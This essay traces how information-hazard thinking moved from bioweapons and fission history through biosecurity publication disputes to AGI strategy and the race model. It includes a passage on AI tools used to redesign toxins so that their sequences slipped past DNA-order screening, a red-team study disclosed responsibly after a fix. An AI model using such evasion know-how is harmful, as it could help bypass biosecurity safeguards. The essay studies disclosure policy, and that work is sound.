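President Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969. In April 1972, states signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which went further than the Geneva Protocol by prohibiting developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then greatly enlarged its programme. Around 1973 its leaders approved Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that looked civilian and eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

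Ken Alibek, who became Biopreparat's deputy director and moved to the United States in 1992, wrote in his memoir *Biohazard* (1999) that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon and assumed that the Americans had simply hidden their programme better. Alibek is a good witness to what the staff believed, but he joined in 1975, after the leadership had made its decision. He also had a motive to remember a belief that made his work look defensive.

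The Soviet programme began in the 1920s, so neither the renunciation nor the convention can have started it. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012), a history by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, emphasises lobbying by Yuri Ovchinnikov, a molecular biologist with access to the Soviet leadership. Political interference had badly damaged Soviet genetics under Stalin and Khrushchev, and Ovchinnikov saw military money as a way to catch up with the West. The convention also had no inspections, so the risk of getting caught was small.

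Either distrust or opportunism would have led Soviet leaders to create Biopreparat. They would have wanted to keep up if they thought the Americans were cheating, and would have seen a chance to get ahead if they thought the Americans had really stopped. The published evidence doesn't show which motive mattered more to the men who took the decision.

American deception may have encouraged the distrust. In Operation Shocker, army sergeant Joseph Cassidy pretended to be a traitor and passed documents to Soviet military intelligence for about twenty years while working for the FBI. David Wise reports in *Cassidy's Run* (2000), his account of the operation, that in the 1960s the documents included false claims of progress on a nerve agent that American chemists had failed to make usable. The planners hoped that Soviet chemists would waste years on it.

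The obvious risk was that the Soviet chemists would succeed, or find something better while trying. Wise raises the possibility that the deception spurred the Soviet Union towards the more powerful nerve agents it later developed. The operation is well documented, but there is little evidence of what effect it had. The Soviet Union already had a large chemical weapons programme and knew that the United States had one too, so it had reason to look for new agents even without Cassidy's documents.

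Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat and intelligence analyst, made a more serious allegation in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 2000. He wrote that the FBI had run a similar deception about biological weapons, to make Moscow think that a secret American programme had survived the renunciation. If so, the FBI was undermining a promise that the rest of the government was asking the world to believe. The claim would explain what Alibek's colleagues thought, but it depends heavily on Garthoff's word. They could have reached the same conclusion by assuming that the Americans behaved as their own government did.

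### Szilard and the fission papers

Early in 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in New York, saw that uranium might be used to make a bomb. Physicists had just learned that a neutron, one of the particles in an atom's nucleus, could split a uranium atom. If each split released more neutrons, those could split further atoms in a chain reaction. On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose laboratory in Paris was working on the same question, suggesting that physicists keep any evidence of these extra neutrons out of the journals. In New York, Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed to hold back his paper.

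Joliot-Curie's group published anyway. In March it reported in *Nature* that splitting uranium released neutrons, and in April it estimated how many. The Americans gave up and published too, so the first attempt at secrecy lasted only a few weeks.

Governments heard about it almost at once. Within days of the April paper, the physicists Georg Joos and Wilhelm Hanle alerted the German education ministry, which called a meeting of experts before the end of the month. Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote separately to the German army, saying that the new physics might produce an explosive far more powerful than any other, and that the first country to use it would have an advantage nobody else could match. In London, George Thomson began asking the British government for uranium.

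This is the best evidence among these cases that publication can lead a state to begin weapons research. The letters of Harteck and Groth are especially relevant because the German army responded to their claim of decisive power by supporting research. But Harteck and Groth were reacting to an experimental result, not to a warning, and a warning without that measurement would have given the army much less to work on.

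Szilard's second attempt, in 1940, went better. With Germany overrunning western Europe, American physicists agreed to send sensitive papers to a committee before publication, and the journals held many of them back until after the war. Fermi withheld a measurement showing that very pure graphite could work in a reactor. In Heidelberg, Walther Bothe made a similar measurement and got a discouraging result, probably because his graphite contained impurities. The German project then relied on heavy water, which was scarce and came from a single plant in Norway. People who consider the secrecy a success argue that publishing Fermi's figure would have exposed Bothe's mistake.

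The historian Mark Walker has challenged part of the story. He found that Hanle had identified the problem of impurities and told the army, whose officials decided that purifying enough graphite would cost too much. German officials also concluded in 1942 that a bomb would take too long to affect the war, and they never paid for an industrial effort on the American scale. Silence may have delayed the German project, but it wasn't the main reason the project failed.

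In the summer of 1939 Szilard helped to write the letter in which Albert Einstein warned Roosevelt that a uranium bomb might be possible and hinted that Germany was interested in one. He kept technical results from an enemy but urged the weapon's strategic importance on a friendly government. His actions are therefore not a precedent for discretion about AGI, which would keep the technology's strategic importance from friendly governments too.

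### Flerov's letter to Stalin

Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, noticed the gap that American censorship had left in the published research. In 1940 he and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium atoms occasionally split on their own, and reported this in an American journal. Early in 1942, while serving as an air force lieutenant in Voronezh, Flerov went to the university library to see how physicists abroad had responded. He found no response, and he saw that papers on fission had stopped appearing, including those by leading American physicists.

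Flerov decided that their work had become secret. In a letter to Stalin that April, he argued that the silence was the best proof of how vigorously other countries were pursuing the problem, and he urged him to start a Soviet programme without delay. Bostrom's remark that suppression can reveal an idea's value describes this almost exactly. Flerov's inference was correct, since American work on a bomb was expanding rapidly.

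The letter's influence is much less certain. Nobody has established that Stalin read it. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) shows that in the autumn of 1941 Soviet agents in London obtained the findings of a British committee which judged that a uranium bomb was feasible. The security service had drafted a memorandum to Stalin about them by March 1942, before Flerov wrote to him. Sergei Kaftanov, who advised the government on science, later said that Flerov had influenced him, but Kaftanov had also seen a captured German officer's notes on uranium. In September 1942 the government ordered work on uranium to resume. Its spies' reports would probably have led to that order even if American journals had kept publishing fission research.

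An open report had reached Soviet scientists two years earlier but had less effect. In May 1940 the *New York Times* reported on its front page that uranium held enormous energy and that German scientists were hard at work on it. George Vernadsky, a historian at Yale, sent the article to his father Vladimir, an eminent geochemist in the Soviet Union. Vladimir persuaded the Academy of Sciences to set up a uranium commission that summer. The commission looked for ore and coordinated research, but the government did not begin a weapons programme.

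### Public warnings and beliefs about rivals

In most of these cases, officials acted on what they thought a particular rival was doing. This is true of the British and American germ programmes and the Soviet decision in 1942, and may be true of the Soviet expansion in the 1970s. The officials' beliefs came from stolen papers, missing papers, refugees and one doubtful magazine article, and several of those beliefs were wrong.

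Steed's article was a public warning that moved a government, but he told British officials that Germany was already running tests, rather than that germs would make a terrible weapon. Germany's first interest in fission is the clearest exception to the pattern, since Harteck and Groth wrote to the army about an opportunity and had no evidence of a foreign bomb programme. Ishii's case is the only one in which general alarm about a weapon, without news of a rival or a technical result, is said to have drawn a state to it, and nobody has traced that story to a reliable source.

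General alarm may still have had an effect that doesn't show in the records. Officials who want money for a weapon have a reason to write that an enemy is building one, whatever first interested them in it. Hankey may also have found Steed's claims believable partly because people had been talking about germ warfare for a decade.

The cases are also a biased sample, because historians study the programmes that states started. They rarely notice a government that heard a warning and did nothing. They are just as unlikely to notice when silence prevented a programme, because a country that never learned of a weapon would have left no record of wanting it.

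## What rules of discretion did biosecurity researchers adopt, and when do they speak out?

In 1940 American physicists agreed to send sensitive papers to a committee before publication. Biologists had no comparable system in 2001, when a team in Australia found that it had accidentally made a virus more dangerous. Over the next two decades, biologists worked out rules of discretion, mostly by arguing over individual papers after they were finished. Some biosecurity specialists then went further and discouraged people from even speculating about threats. That norm is much more like discretion about AGI than any dispute over laboratory data is.

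### Four publication disputes

Australian researchers trying to control mouse populations altered mousepox, a relative of smallpox, and the new virus killed even vaccinated mice. Someone might be able to alter smallpox so that it kills vaccinated people. Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018), in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, recount the dispute that followed publication. The Australian government had thought it safer to publish, largely because another group might otherwise make a similar change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do. Critics replied that such information could only endanger people. Other scientists at the team's institution said the result was predictable, so the team should never have done the experiment. Some experts were grateful for the mousepox paper because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on smallpox drugs.

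Lewis and colleagues also mention stories of researchers who got a surprising result of this kind and threw out their virus stocks without publishing. If the stories are true, the next team could run into the same danger without warning.

*A New Synthesis for Dual Use Research of Concern* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2015) credits a 2004 report by the US National Research Council with the phrase "dual use dilemma", for beneficial research whose results someone could misuse. The government also set up an advisory panel, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity. According to *One Study, Two Paths*, David Resnik and colleagues surveyed 400 life-science journals, and only about twelve of the 155 that replied (7.7%) had a written policy on dual-use papers. One editor seems to have thought that a dual-use policy would mean using two methods of peer review.

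The board's big test came in September 2011, when the Dutch virologist Ron Fouchier told a conference in Malta that he had made H5N1 bird flu contagious between mammals in his laboratory. According to *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers*, he described the result as "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make", and the press seized on it. Fouchier had submitted his paper to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who had reached a similar conclusion with a different experiment, submitted his to *Nature*.

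The journals' editors asked the board for advice. In December, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the board voted unanimously against publishing either paper with the details needed to repeat the work. Its members judged that the benefits for vaccines, treatments and monitoring wild birds did not justify the risk of misuse. The board's chair said that people with a legitimate need should still get the full results.

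But the government had no ready way to give the results to those people and nobody else. *A New Approach to Evaluating the Risk–Benefit Equation* traces the difficulty to a 1985 directive under which American research was either free to publish or classified. Classifying these papers was impractical because the scientists had done the work in unclassified laboratories. The Dutch government required Fouchier to get an export licence for his manuscript. Flu researchers announced a voluntary pause in such experiments in January 2012. In March the board reviewed revised manuscripts and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six for Fouchier's. Both papers appeared in full within three months.

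By then the attempt to keep the details from terrorists had made the research famous. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public quarrel over whether to release something shows adversaries which approaches experts consider most dangerous. Such a quarrel may also reward scientists who want notoriety.

The third dispute concerned a new type of botulinum toxin, which its discoverers reported in 2013 and called type H. They said that existing antitoxins did not work against it, and they themselves asked to publish without its genetic sequence. The journal agreed because no treatment was known. As a result, few other groups could work on a treatment or check the claim. When other laboratories eventually received samples, they found that the toxin was less novel than the team had thought and that an existing antitoxin neutralised it. Commenting on the reassessment, Paul Keim wrote that it was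 unethical to impede competitors "for personal, professional, or commercial motives". Bostrom quotes Arthur Kantrowitz making much the same complaint about secrecy.

David Evans and colleagues at the University of Alberta built horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from synthetic DNA. Critics said publishing the work would help someone recreate smallpox. Evans thought governments had to accept that this was now possible and prepare for it. Two journals rejected the paper before *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after the journal's dual-use committee had reviewed it.

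Critics of the horsepox work had to decide whether to object publicly, since doing so would draw attention to the research that worried them. One of them explains the choice in *Anonymous answers*, a set of interviews with biosecurity experts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. This expert thought the danger was getting too little attention and only governments could fix it, so someone had to publicise it. The expert also doubted that publicity would help an adversary much, because people skilled enough to use such research can already read the literature, and those who get the idea from a news story will struggle to carry it out.

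### Deciding before the results exist

Lewis and colleagues make three recommendations:

1. Anticipate which work may produce hazardous information before doing it.
2. Consider how much the information would help good actors as well as bad ones.
3. Disclose it in the way that most disadvantages bad actors relative to good ones.

The first recommendation addresses a problem with the timing of the bird flu dispute. A funder or laboratory can redesign a proposed experiment quietly, but by December 2011 the board was dealing with finished papers and a result that newspapers had already reported.

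Lewis and colleagues estimate how much a finding would help someone do harm by starting from what is already widely available. A dangerous project usually needs several pieces of knowledge, and the hardest piece to discover is the most hazardous one to publish. The risk also depends on who the adversaries are. Defenders who face a few highly skilled adversaries can share an easily discovered idea, because those adversaries probably have it or will soon. But when there are many unskilled adversaries, even an easy idea may be worth withholding, because most of them would never think of it.

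This reasoning gives different answers in the different disputes. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure for toxin H, which might make a weapon of terror but would be hard to use for mass killing. They set a higher bar for disclosure on mousepox, because the worst case is an epidemic of vaccine-resistant smallpox. For bird flu, they also consider the risk that the same dangerous changes could arise naturally. Withholding the results hinders terrorists, but it also hinders the people who monitor wild viruses for those changes.

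Their third recommendation allows for many options between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A journal can check who gets the data. Scientists can write in technical language and avoid pointing out a misuse that readers would otherwise have to work out themselves.

Lewis and colleagues write that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating a danger does more harm than overestimating it. This advice is hard to reconcile with their own evidence from toxin H, where caution prolonged the uncertainty because other laboratories needed the withheld material to discover that the alarm was mistaken. They partly allow for this by adding that information that clarifies a hazard is very valuable.

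They also state as fact that the Geneva Protocol inspired Japan's biological weapons programme and that American concern prompted al-Qaeda's, but both claims go beyond the evidence. The advice about laboratory results doesn't depend on either story, but without them the advice to avoid drawing attention to threats has much less historical support.

RAND, an American research organisation, has turned similar advice into an office procedure. Under its *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a project leader fills in a form before the work gets approval. The form takes less than half an hour and covers what hazardous information the project might produce, who could misuse it and what good it could do. Within eight weeks of the start, and no later than the project's midpoint, the team fills in a longer form, which takes about an hour. The team repeats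 both forms before publishing, in case the work has produced something unexpected.

The team scores the likelihood and the consequences of misuse from 1 to 5, and managers look up the pair of scores on a five-by-five grid. In the framework's worked example, a project with a likelihood of 3 and a consequence of 2 may go ahead, but the team must leave its methods and sensitive data out of the publication. The grid's designers acknowledge that it is crude. The lowest likelihood score can cover both a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance, so the designers advise extra care with events that are unlikely but catastrophic. Managers may call in a review board with outside members, but they decide when to do so and make the final decision.

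The framework's main historical example is wrong in several respects. In its account, al-Zawahiri started an anthrax programme in 2001, replicated methods from scientific journals and began growing the bacteria. The programme began two years earlier, and the better evidence is that it never got as far as growing the bacteria. An organisation that uses this example to calibrate its scores will overrate how much a journal article can help a terrorist group.

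### The unilateralist's curse

Even careful rules can fail if each person applies them alone, because the most optimistic person decides for the rest. Bostrom and the philosophers Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the unilateralist's curse. Suppose ten well-meaning people learn of a finding that nobody should publish, and each independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one discloses it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. With fifty people, it rises to about 92%.

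The 2019 essay *Bioinfohazards*, by Crawford, Adamson and Ladish, describes a case in which people released a disease rather than information. In the 1990s, New Zealand's government refused permission to use a rabbit virus for pest control. The virus began to spread anyway in 1997, and the authorities believe that farmers had smuggled it in and released it.

The usual remedy is to consult others and accept the group's judgement. If the ten people vote and disclosure needs six votes, the chance of wrongly publishing falls below three in a million. That holds only if their mistakes are independent. People who trained together and trust the same few experts tend to make the same mistakes, and if all ten always erred together, a vote would leave the risk at 5%. Consulting people also means telling them about the hazard, which conflicts with the aim of limiting who knows.

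The same arithmetic can work against openness. Suppose the finding should be published, but any one of ten people can block it, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly judging it dangerous. The chance that at least one of them blocks it is again about 40%. Funders, employers, editors and security officials can often block a paper, so the most pessimistic of them may stop a useful warning.

### The stricter norm among effective altruists

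Effective altruists try to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good, and many work on preventing catastrophic pandemics. Crawford and colleagues write that newcomers to this work heard that anyone who was not already an expert should stay away from the topic, because speculation about powerful biological weapons might inspire terrorists or rogue states and would not make anyone safer. Calling out "Info hazard!" could end a discussion without an explanation, since the reasons might be hazardous too.

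There are good arguments for such a norm. Crawford and colleagues point out that biosecurity researchers probably far outnumber would-be bioterrorists and are often better educated and more creative. If they brainstorm in public, they may produce more dangerous ideas than the terrorists would. New technology can also make a harmless publication dangerous years later. Since publication can't be undone, a group keeps more options open by staying silent.

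The three authors nevertheless thought the movement had gone too far. They had seen people shut down conversations about information that was already public, and turn discussions of biology into discussions of information hazards.

Critics' main objection is that secrecy keeps mistakes from being found. Eleven experts, all mid-career or later, anonymously answered questions from 80,000 Hours about information hazards. One said that a small number of people had used concern about information hazards to gain a great deal of power in the field. This expert liked most of them but had seen their reasoning on subjects where their claims could be checked, and thought they made too many errors to deserve such trust. The expert said that their ideas about the main threats probably contained severe mistakes, but that nobody outside the group knew enough to find them.

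Crawford and colleagues give an example of how talking to outsiders can help researchers catch such a mistake. In the early 1970s a graduate student told people outside her laboratory about an experiment the laboratory was planning with a tumour virus. One of them, Robert Pollack, pointed out how it might endanger people, a risk the laboratory had not fully thought through. Concern about such experiments led scientists to call a voluntary pause in 1974 and then meet at Asilomar in California, where they agreed on strict guidelines for continuing.

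Newcomers suffer most from the norm. Another expert, on entering the field, found it surprisingly hard even to define the problem, because nobody would say what it was. Junior people who cannot discuss threats tend to fall back on a short list of approved projects, such as stockpiling protective equipment, without being able to judge them. Buying $500 respirators for 80 million people, about 1% of the world's population, would cost $40 billion. An advocate who asks a government for that much has to explain why ordinary masks would not be enough, which requires describing the threat.

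Secrecy can also keep information from the people who are supposed to stop an attack. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, must decide whether a customer's sequence is dangerous. One expert said the US government gives them only some of the sequences it considers harmful, because it worries about spreading the rest.

Defenders of caution reply that researchers can choose their audience instead of discussing threats publicly. The expert who worried most about attention hazards told 80,000 Hours that just acknowledging a way to do harm can be the most dangerous information. This expert shares threats with policymakers and specialists who need to know, and goes public only when there is no other way to reach them. On this view, biosecurity needs more experts but should not become a mass movement. Another expert complained of colleagues who find a frightening paper and then write a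 second one explaining exactly how to misuse it.

The first of these experts cited the atomic bomb, saying that in the early 1940s even the possibility of such a weapon was a closely guarded secret. But Soviet scientists and spies learned of it anyway. Silence hinders a lone attacker, who has no spies and may not follow the literature, more than it hinders a state that has spies and scientists who read the literature.

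The disagreement is partly about what inspires attackers. One expert would talk about the practical obstacles, because a story about killing a billion people from a garage is far more attractive than an accurate account of years of expensive failure and a good chance of arrest. Al-Zawahiri's message supports this view. But such an account has to stay general, because specifics would give an attacker a list of problems to solve.

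Nobody can count the attacks that secrecy has prevented. Its critics rely mostly on their own experience, though they can point to errors that secrecy prolonged, as with toxin H. The case for secrecy is strongest for specific methods, which a reader could use. It is much weaker for the general claim that engineered diseases could be catastrophic, because governments and film-makers have known this for decades.

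### Mirror life

In December 2024 a group that included some of these cautious specialists published a warning about mirror bacteria, which nobody can yet make. Many of life's molecules could exist in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. All known life builds its proteins from one form and its DNA from the other, and a mirror bacterium would reverse both. Adamala, Agashe and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Confronting risks of mirror life* that immune systems and natural predators might fail to stop such a bacterium. It could then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. They thought that making one was at least a decade away and recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence of safety emerged.

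Researchers worked quietly on the risk from mirror life for years before they warned the public. Ornes reports in *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in the biosecurity group at Open Philanthropy, a large funder linked to effective altruism, suggested looking into it. In 2019 the organisation began funding Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to research it and other threats. Noema's *The Doomsday Organism* recounts that scientists discussed the danger mostly in small private meetings until 38 of them, including two Nobel laureates, went public with an article in *Science* and a 299-page technical report.

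The researchers who warned about mirror bacteria acknowledged in their report that publishing it would draw attention to something destructive, and that drawing attention to a threat is not always the best response. They published because they feared what well-meaning scientists might do. Making mirror life was a long-standing ambition in their field, and without a warning somebody would probably have achieved it in the ordinary course of research. *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, a post on the EA Forum, reproduces their reasoning.

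This was a sound reason to speak. Private warnings could not have reached every laboratory that might one day try to make mirror bacteria, and scientists who did not want to cause a catastrophe would probably listen. The idea was also already public. George Church, one of the 38, had described the attractions of mirror life in *Regenesis*, a popular book he wrote with Ed Regis. Most of the 38 had at first doubted that mirror bacteria could pose a major risk, so they had seen how easily a competent scientist could miss it. Scientists would also give up little by stopping, because chemists can make the useful mirror molecules without making a living organism.

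Officials responded quickly. According to *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for 'mirror life' bio-hazards*, the British government's chief scientific adviser chaired an expert meeting on the subject in January 2025, and the research service of the US Congress published a briefing that month. Conferences followed in Paris and Manchester, and Germany's biological safety commission endorsed the group's recommendations in September. This is a lot of attention for a danger at least ten years away, though none of it amounts to a binding ban.

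Some scientists think the warning went too far. *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* reports that Ting Zhu, who makes mirror-image molecules, and others think it is too early to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical benefits. *Mirror life at the crossroads* describes two Japanese symposia whose participants agreed that safety management was essential but wanted rules based on evidence and open discussion. Publishing the warning was useful partly because it drew these objections. If the danger is exaggerated, Zhu and his colleagues are among those best placed to show it, and they could not have done so while the warning was discussed only in private meetings.

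The warning may also have helped the rest of biosecurity. In the comments on *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks*, one reader welcomed a worst case that people could examine in public, after years of outsiders having to take the experts' word. Another replied that the debates over altered viruses had already provided such cases.

There is no public sign that the warning has inspired anyone to build mirror bacteria as a weapon. This is only weak evidence that the warning was harmless, because hardly anyone could attempt the work yet and anyone running a secret programme would hide it. Secret defensive work on germs has often looked like weapons work to a rival, so Adamala and colleagues tried to reduce that risk by recommending that any research on defences take place openly and internationally.

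### Repairing the weakness before describing it

Mirror life posed no immediate threat in 2024, so researchers could warn the world first and look for remedies afterwards. Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, faced a more urgent problem in 2023. For a workshop on AI and biosecurity, he and two colleagues used AI tools to redesign a known toxin on a computer. They sent the new sequences to four companies that make DNA and use software to flag dangerous orders. Almost all of the sequences passed the screening.

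According to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an official from the US National Security Council held up the paper at the workshop and told Horvitz that he probably did not want to distribute it. The team kept quiet and spent ten months working with the companies on a fix. In Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*, Horvitz says that they borrowed this approach from computer security, where researchers report a flaw privately and describe it in public only after the manufacturer has fixed it. The improved software caught almost all the sequences that seemed likely to be hazardous. It is unknown how many of the proteins would have been toxic, because nobody made them.

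The team then had to decide how much to publish. Horvitz consulted government agencies and biosecurity organisations. Some wanted full openness so that others could repeat and extend the work, and some wanted restraint. *Science* rejected the first version because it was too vague to reproduce. Horvitz was not surprised, since attackers can also reproduce a method that other scientists can reproduce.

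The solution was tiered access, which the bird flu board had lacked. The article, published in *Science* in October 2025, gave the findings in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the data and software in tiers according to how hazardous they are. Researchers must give their identity, employer and purpose to request access. A committee of experts reviews each request, and approved researchers sign an agreement that can forbid them to share the material. The organisation can release material once the risk has passed, and another trusted body would take over if it closed. In WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*, Horvitz said that no scientific publication had managed hazardous information this way before.

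The arrangement has weaknesses. The committee decides who may check the study, so a sceptic without a suitable employer may never see the data. Microsoft gave the organisation an endowment to run the scheme, which secures its future but means that one party to the research funds the body that controls access to it. Tiered access also works for data hazards such as software and sequences, but not for an idea that fits in one sentence, because a published summary would reveal it.

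The summary itself disclosed that screening had failed. Crawford and colleagues had worried about such news years earlier, because some dangerous people may have assumed that DNA companies monitored every order until they read articles saying otherwise. The repair addresses this concern only for companies that use the improved software. Screening in the United States has been voluntary, which The Scientist's *It’s not safe to leave biosecurity to the honor system* criticizes in support of a 2026 bill that would require it. GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* also asks American legislators to require screening, which its signatories could hardly have done without disclosing the gap.

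Others have since proposed similar limits on access to the AI tools themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) describes a plan from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security organisation in Washington, to base access to a biological AI tool on how risky the tool is.

### When AI developers warn about their own models

Since 2025 the companies that build general-purpose AI models have warned that their own models might help people make biological weapons. In May of that year Anthropic introduced stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain biological and other weapons of mass destruction. In June OpenAI said it expected its coming models to reach a level at which they could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. In July it applied the corresponding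 safeguards to ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the product had reached that level.

Al-Zawahiri credited his enemies with telling him that biological weapons were simple to make. A developer who says that a model might help a novice make one is saying something similar, and millions of people may hear it. Developers hedge their claims much more than William Cohen did with his bag of sugar, but news reports often drop the hedges, and a would-be attacker is unlikely to read the technical document.

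Unlike American officials in the 1990s, who could not stop al-Qaeda from reading a library book, a developer can make its model refuse dangerous requests, watch for suspicious users and close their accounts. The warning also usually comes with an announcement of these measures. A novice who responds to it by asking that model for help may be more likely to get caught there than anywhere else.

This protection doesn't extend to models that other people release without safeguards. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* predicts that open-source or careless developers will publish such models, and reports that only 3% of specialised biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, judged 13 of these tools high-risk, eight of them open-source. Someone who can't get help from a well-guarded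 model may look for an unguarded one. A company's warning about its own product can therefore draw attention to a danger it doesn't control.

The second difference is that the developer is creating the capability it warns about. If it kept the danger to itself, governments, customers and independent scientists would not know that its safeguards needed checking. If it instead briefed officials privately and told the public only that safeguards exist, much as the most cautious experts advise, the public would have to trust a company with a commercial interest in releasing the model. The company also has some interest in sounding alarming, because warning that a model is dangerous implies that it is capable.

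No published study appears to have measured whether these statements attract people who want biological weapons. The developers hold some of the data needed for one. They could count the dangerous requests their systems block in the weeks before and after an announcement, and compare them with requests about weapons the announcement did not mention. A rise would be hard to interpret, because journalists, researchers and curious users also test a model after reading that it might be dangerous. Investigators would need to find out what the most persistent requesters did next, and the companies would miss anyone who had moved to a model running on their own computer.

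## How did this reasoning reach people working on AGI?

Writers on AI began using Bostrom's vocabulary of information hazards within two years of his paper, and published texts show how it reached them. By 2019 some AI organisations were withholding technical results and comparing their choices with those of biologists. The belief that governments should not hear how much AGI matters is harder to trace. A few people have said they held it, but nobody seems to have published it as a policy, and fear of a race to build AGI explains it better than biologists' reasoning about information hazards does.

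### An institute that worked on both subjects

Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and ran it until the university closed it in 2024. He classified information hazards there, and the institute later had separate teams working on biological risk and AI governance. Anders Sandberg and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, also from the institute, co-wrote Lewis and Millett's paper on information hazards in biotechnology. Sandberg had already helped to name the unilateralist's curse, and *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) thanks him for discussing its model of a race to build AI.

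The two fields also shared a funder. In 2018 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of up to about £13.3 million to the institute, for work that included AI and biosecurity. Snyder-Beattie later ran Open Philanthropy's biosecurity grants.

People working on biosecurity and people working on AGI also shared forums. In one online debate about whether to discuss catastrophic risks openly, people who worked on biological risk argued for caution. The essay that started the debate used AI risk as its example of a danger so widely known that discussing it could do no further harm. Another participant objected that biosecurity researchers were rediscovering the reasoning behind American nuclear secrecy law.

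So people in AI had every opportunity to learn biosecurity's habits, but that is only weak evidence that they copied them. The institute's researchers were fairly open about what AI might mean for states. *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (Kumar, 2016), a grant page from the Future of Life Institute, records a recommendation of $1.5 million for a joint Oxford-Cambridge research centre to develop policies on long-term AI for governments and industry to enact. Allan Dafoe, who led the institute's work on AI governance, told a conference of effective altruists in 2017 that superhuman AI would probably arrive within several decades and transform international politics. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2016) sets out the considerations that should carry extra weight in policy on superintelligence.

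None of this amounts to pressing the idea on a defence ministry, which someone who had published a philosophy chapter about it could still think unwise. But researchers who thought the idea itself was dangerous would hardly have put the transcript of Dafoe's talk online.

### The race model

A paper by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman is the best-documented step from the classification to AI. They call the danger of knowing more about capabilities an information hazard and cite Bostrom's 2011 paper, but they don't mention biology.

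Each team's capability in the model is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. When *µ* is high, skill matters more than skimping on safety. Suppose *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, and one of them considers lowering its safety level, *s*, by a small amount, *ε*. This would raise its chance of winning by *ε*/*µ*. Winning rather than losing to a rival is worth *s* times the enmity, *e*, so the expected gain is *εse*/*µ*. However, the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case lowering safety only makes its own AI more dangerous, for an expected loss of *ε*/*n*. The gain and loss are equal when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ*/(*en*) is greater than 1, every team takes full precautions.

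Two teams with *µ* = 2 and the maximum enmity of 1 therefore take full precautions if they know neither team's capability, and the chance of disaster is zero. By the paper's formulas, the chance rises to 33% if each team knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take fewer precautions, as does a leading team that knows a rival is close behind.

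In this model, full openness can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability. With *µ* and *e* both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 50% if the two teams know nothing, 78% if each knows only its own capability and 67% if they know both. Armstrong and colleagues therefore suggest encouraging teams to share more when enmity is low and skill matters little, and to keep their knowledge private when the opposite is true.

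The result about knowledge doesn't support discretion towards governments, because every team in the model has already entered the race and knows the prize. The result about the number of teams is more relevant. If *µ* = 2, *e* = 1 and nobody knows anything, raising the number of teams from two to five raises the chance of disaster from zero to 60%. Someone who expects a warning to bring three more governments into the race could use this to argue for silence.

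Armstrong and colleagues don't make that argument. They recommend merging teams, building trust between nations and agreeing on common aims, and note that secrecy can hinder trust. Governments can't take these steps for a technology whose importance they haven't recognised. In one version of the model, where each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a lot, extra teams can also lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that gambled.

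### Openness about what?

OpenAI's founding in 2015 set off an argument about how much of their research and software AI developers should publish. The argument divided people who agreed that AGI would matter enormously. Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed with each other about it. She thought many people were right to fear concentrating the power to create AGI and decide its values.

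Bostrom gave the fullest answer in 2017, in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, arguing that the effects of openness depend on what a developer is open about. Publishing algorithms and code would narrow the gap between competitors. Suppose an adequate safety mechanism takes six months to build after the rest of an AI is working. A developer with a long lead can wait and stay ahead, but one with close rivals may lose the lead to somebody less careful if it waits. Bostrom considered this an important argument against openness about code and science in the last stages of a race, but a much less important one while advanced AI was far away.

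Bostrom treated openness about capabilities separately. If a government could see what AI systems were able to do and how fast they were improving, it would know when and where to step in, and would be more likely to nationalise the leading projects. He did not assume that nationalisation would be bad, since that would depend on who would otherwise control advanced AI. Openness about capabilities would also help society plan, and would attract investment in safety when the danger was real. However, he also cited the race model, in which knowledge of capabilities makes things worse. On balance, he tentatively judged that it would be good for many different people to have more foresight.

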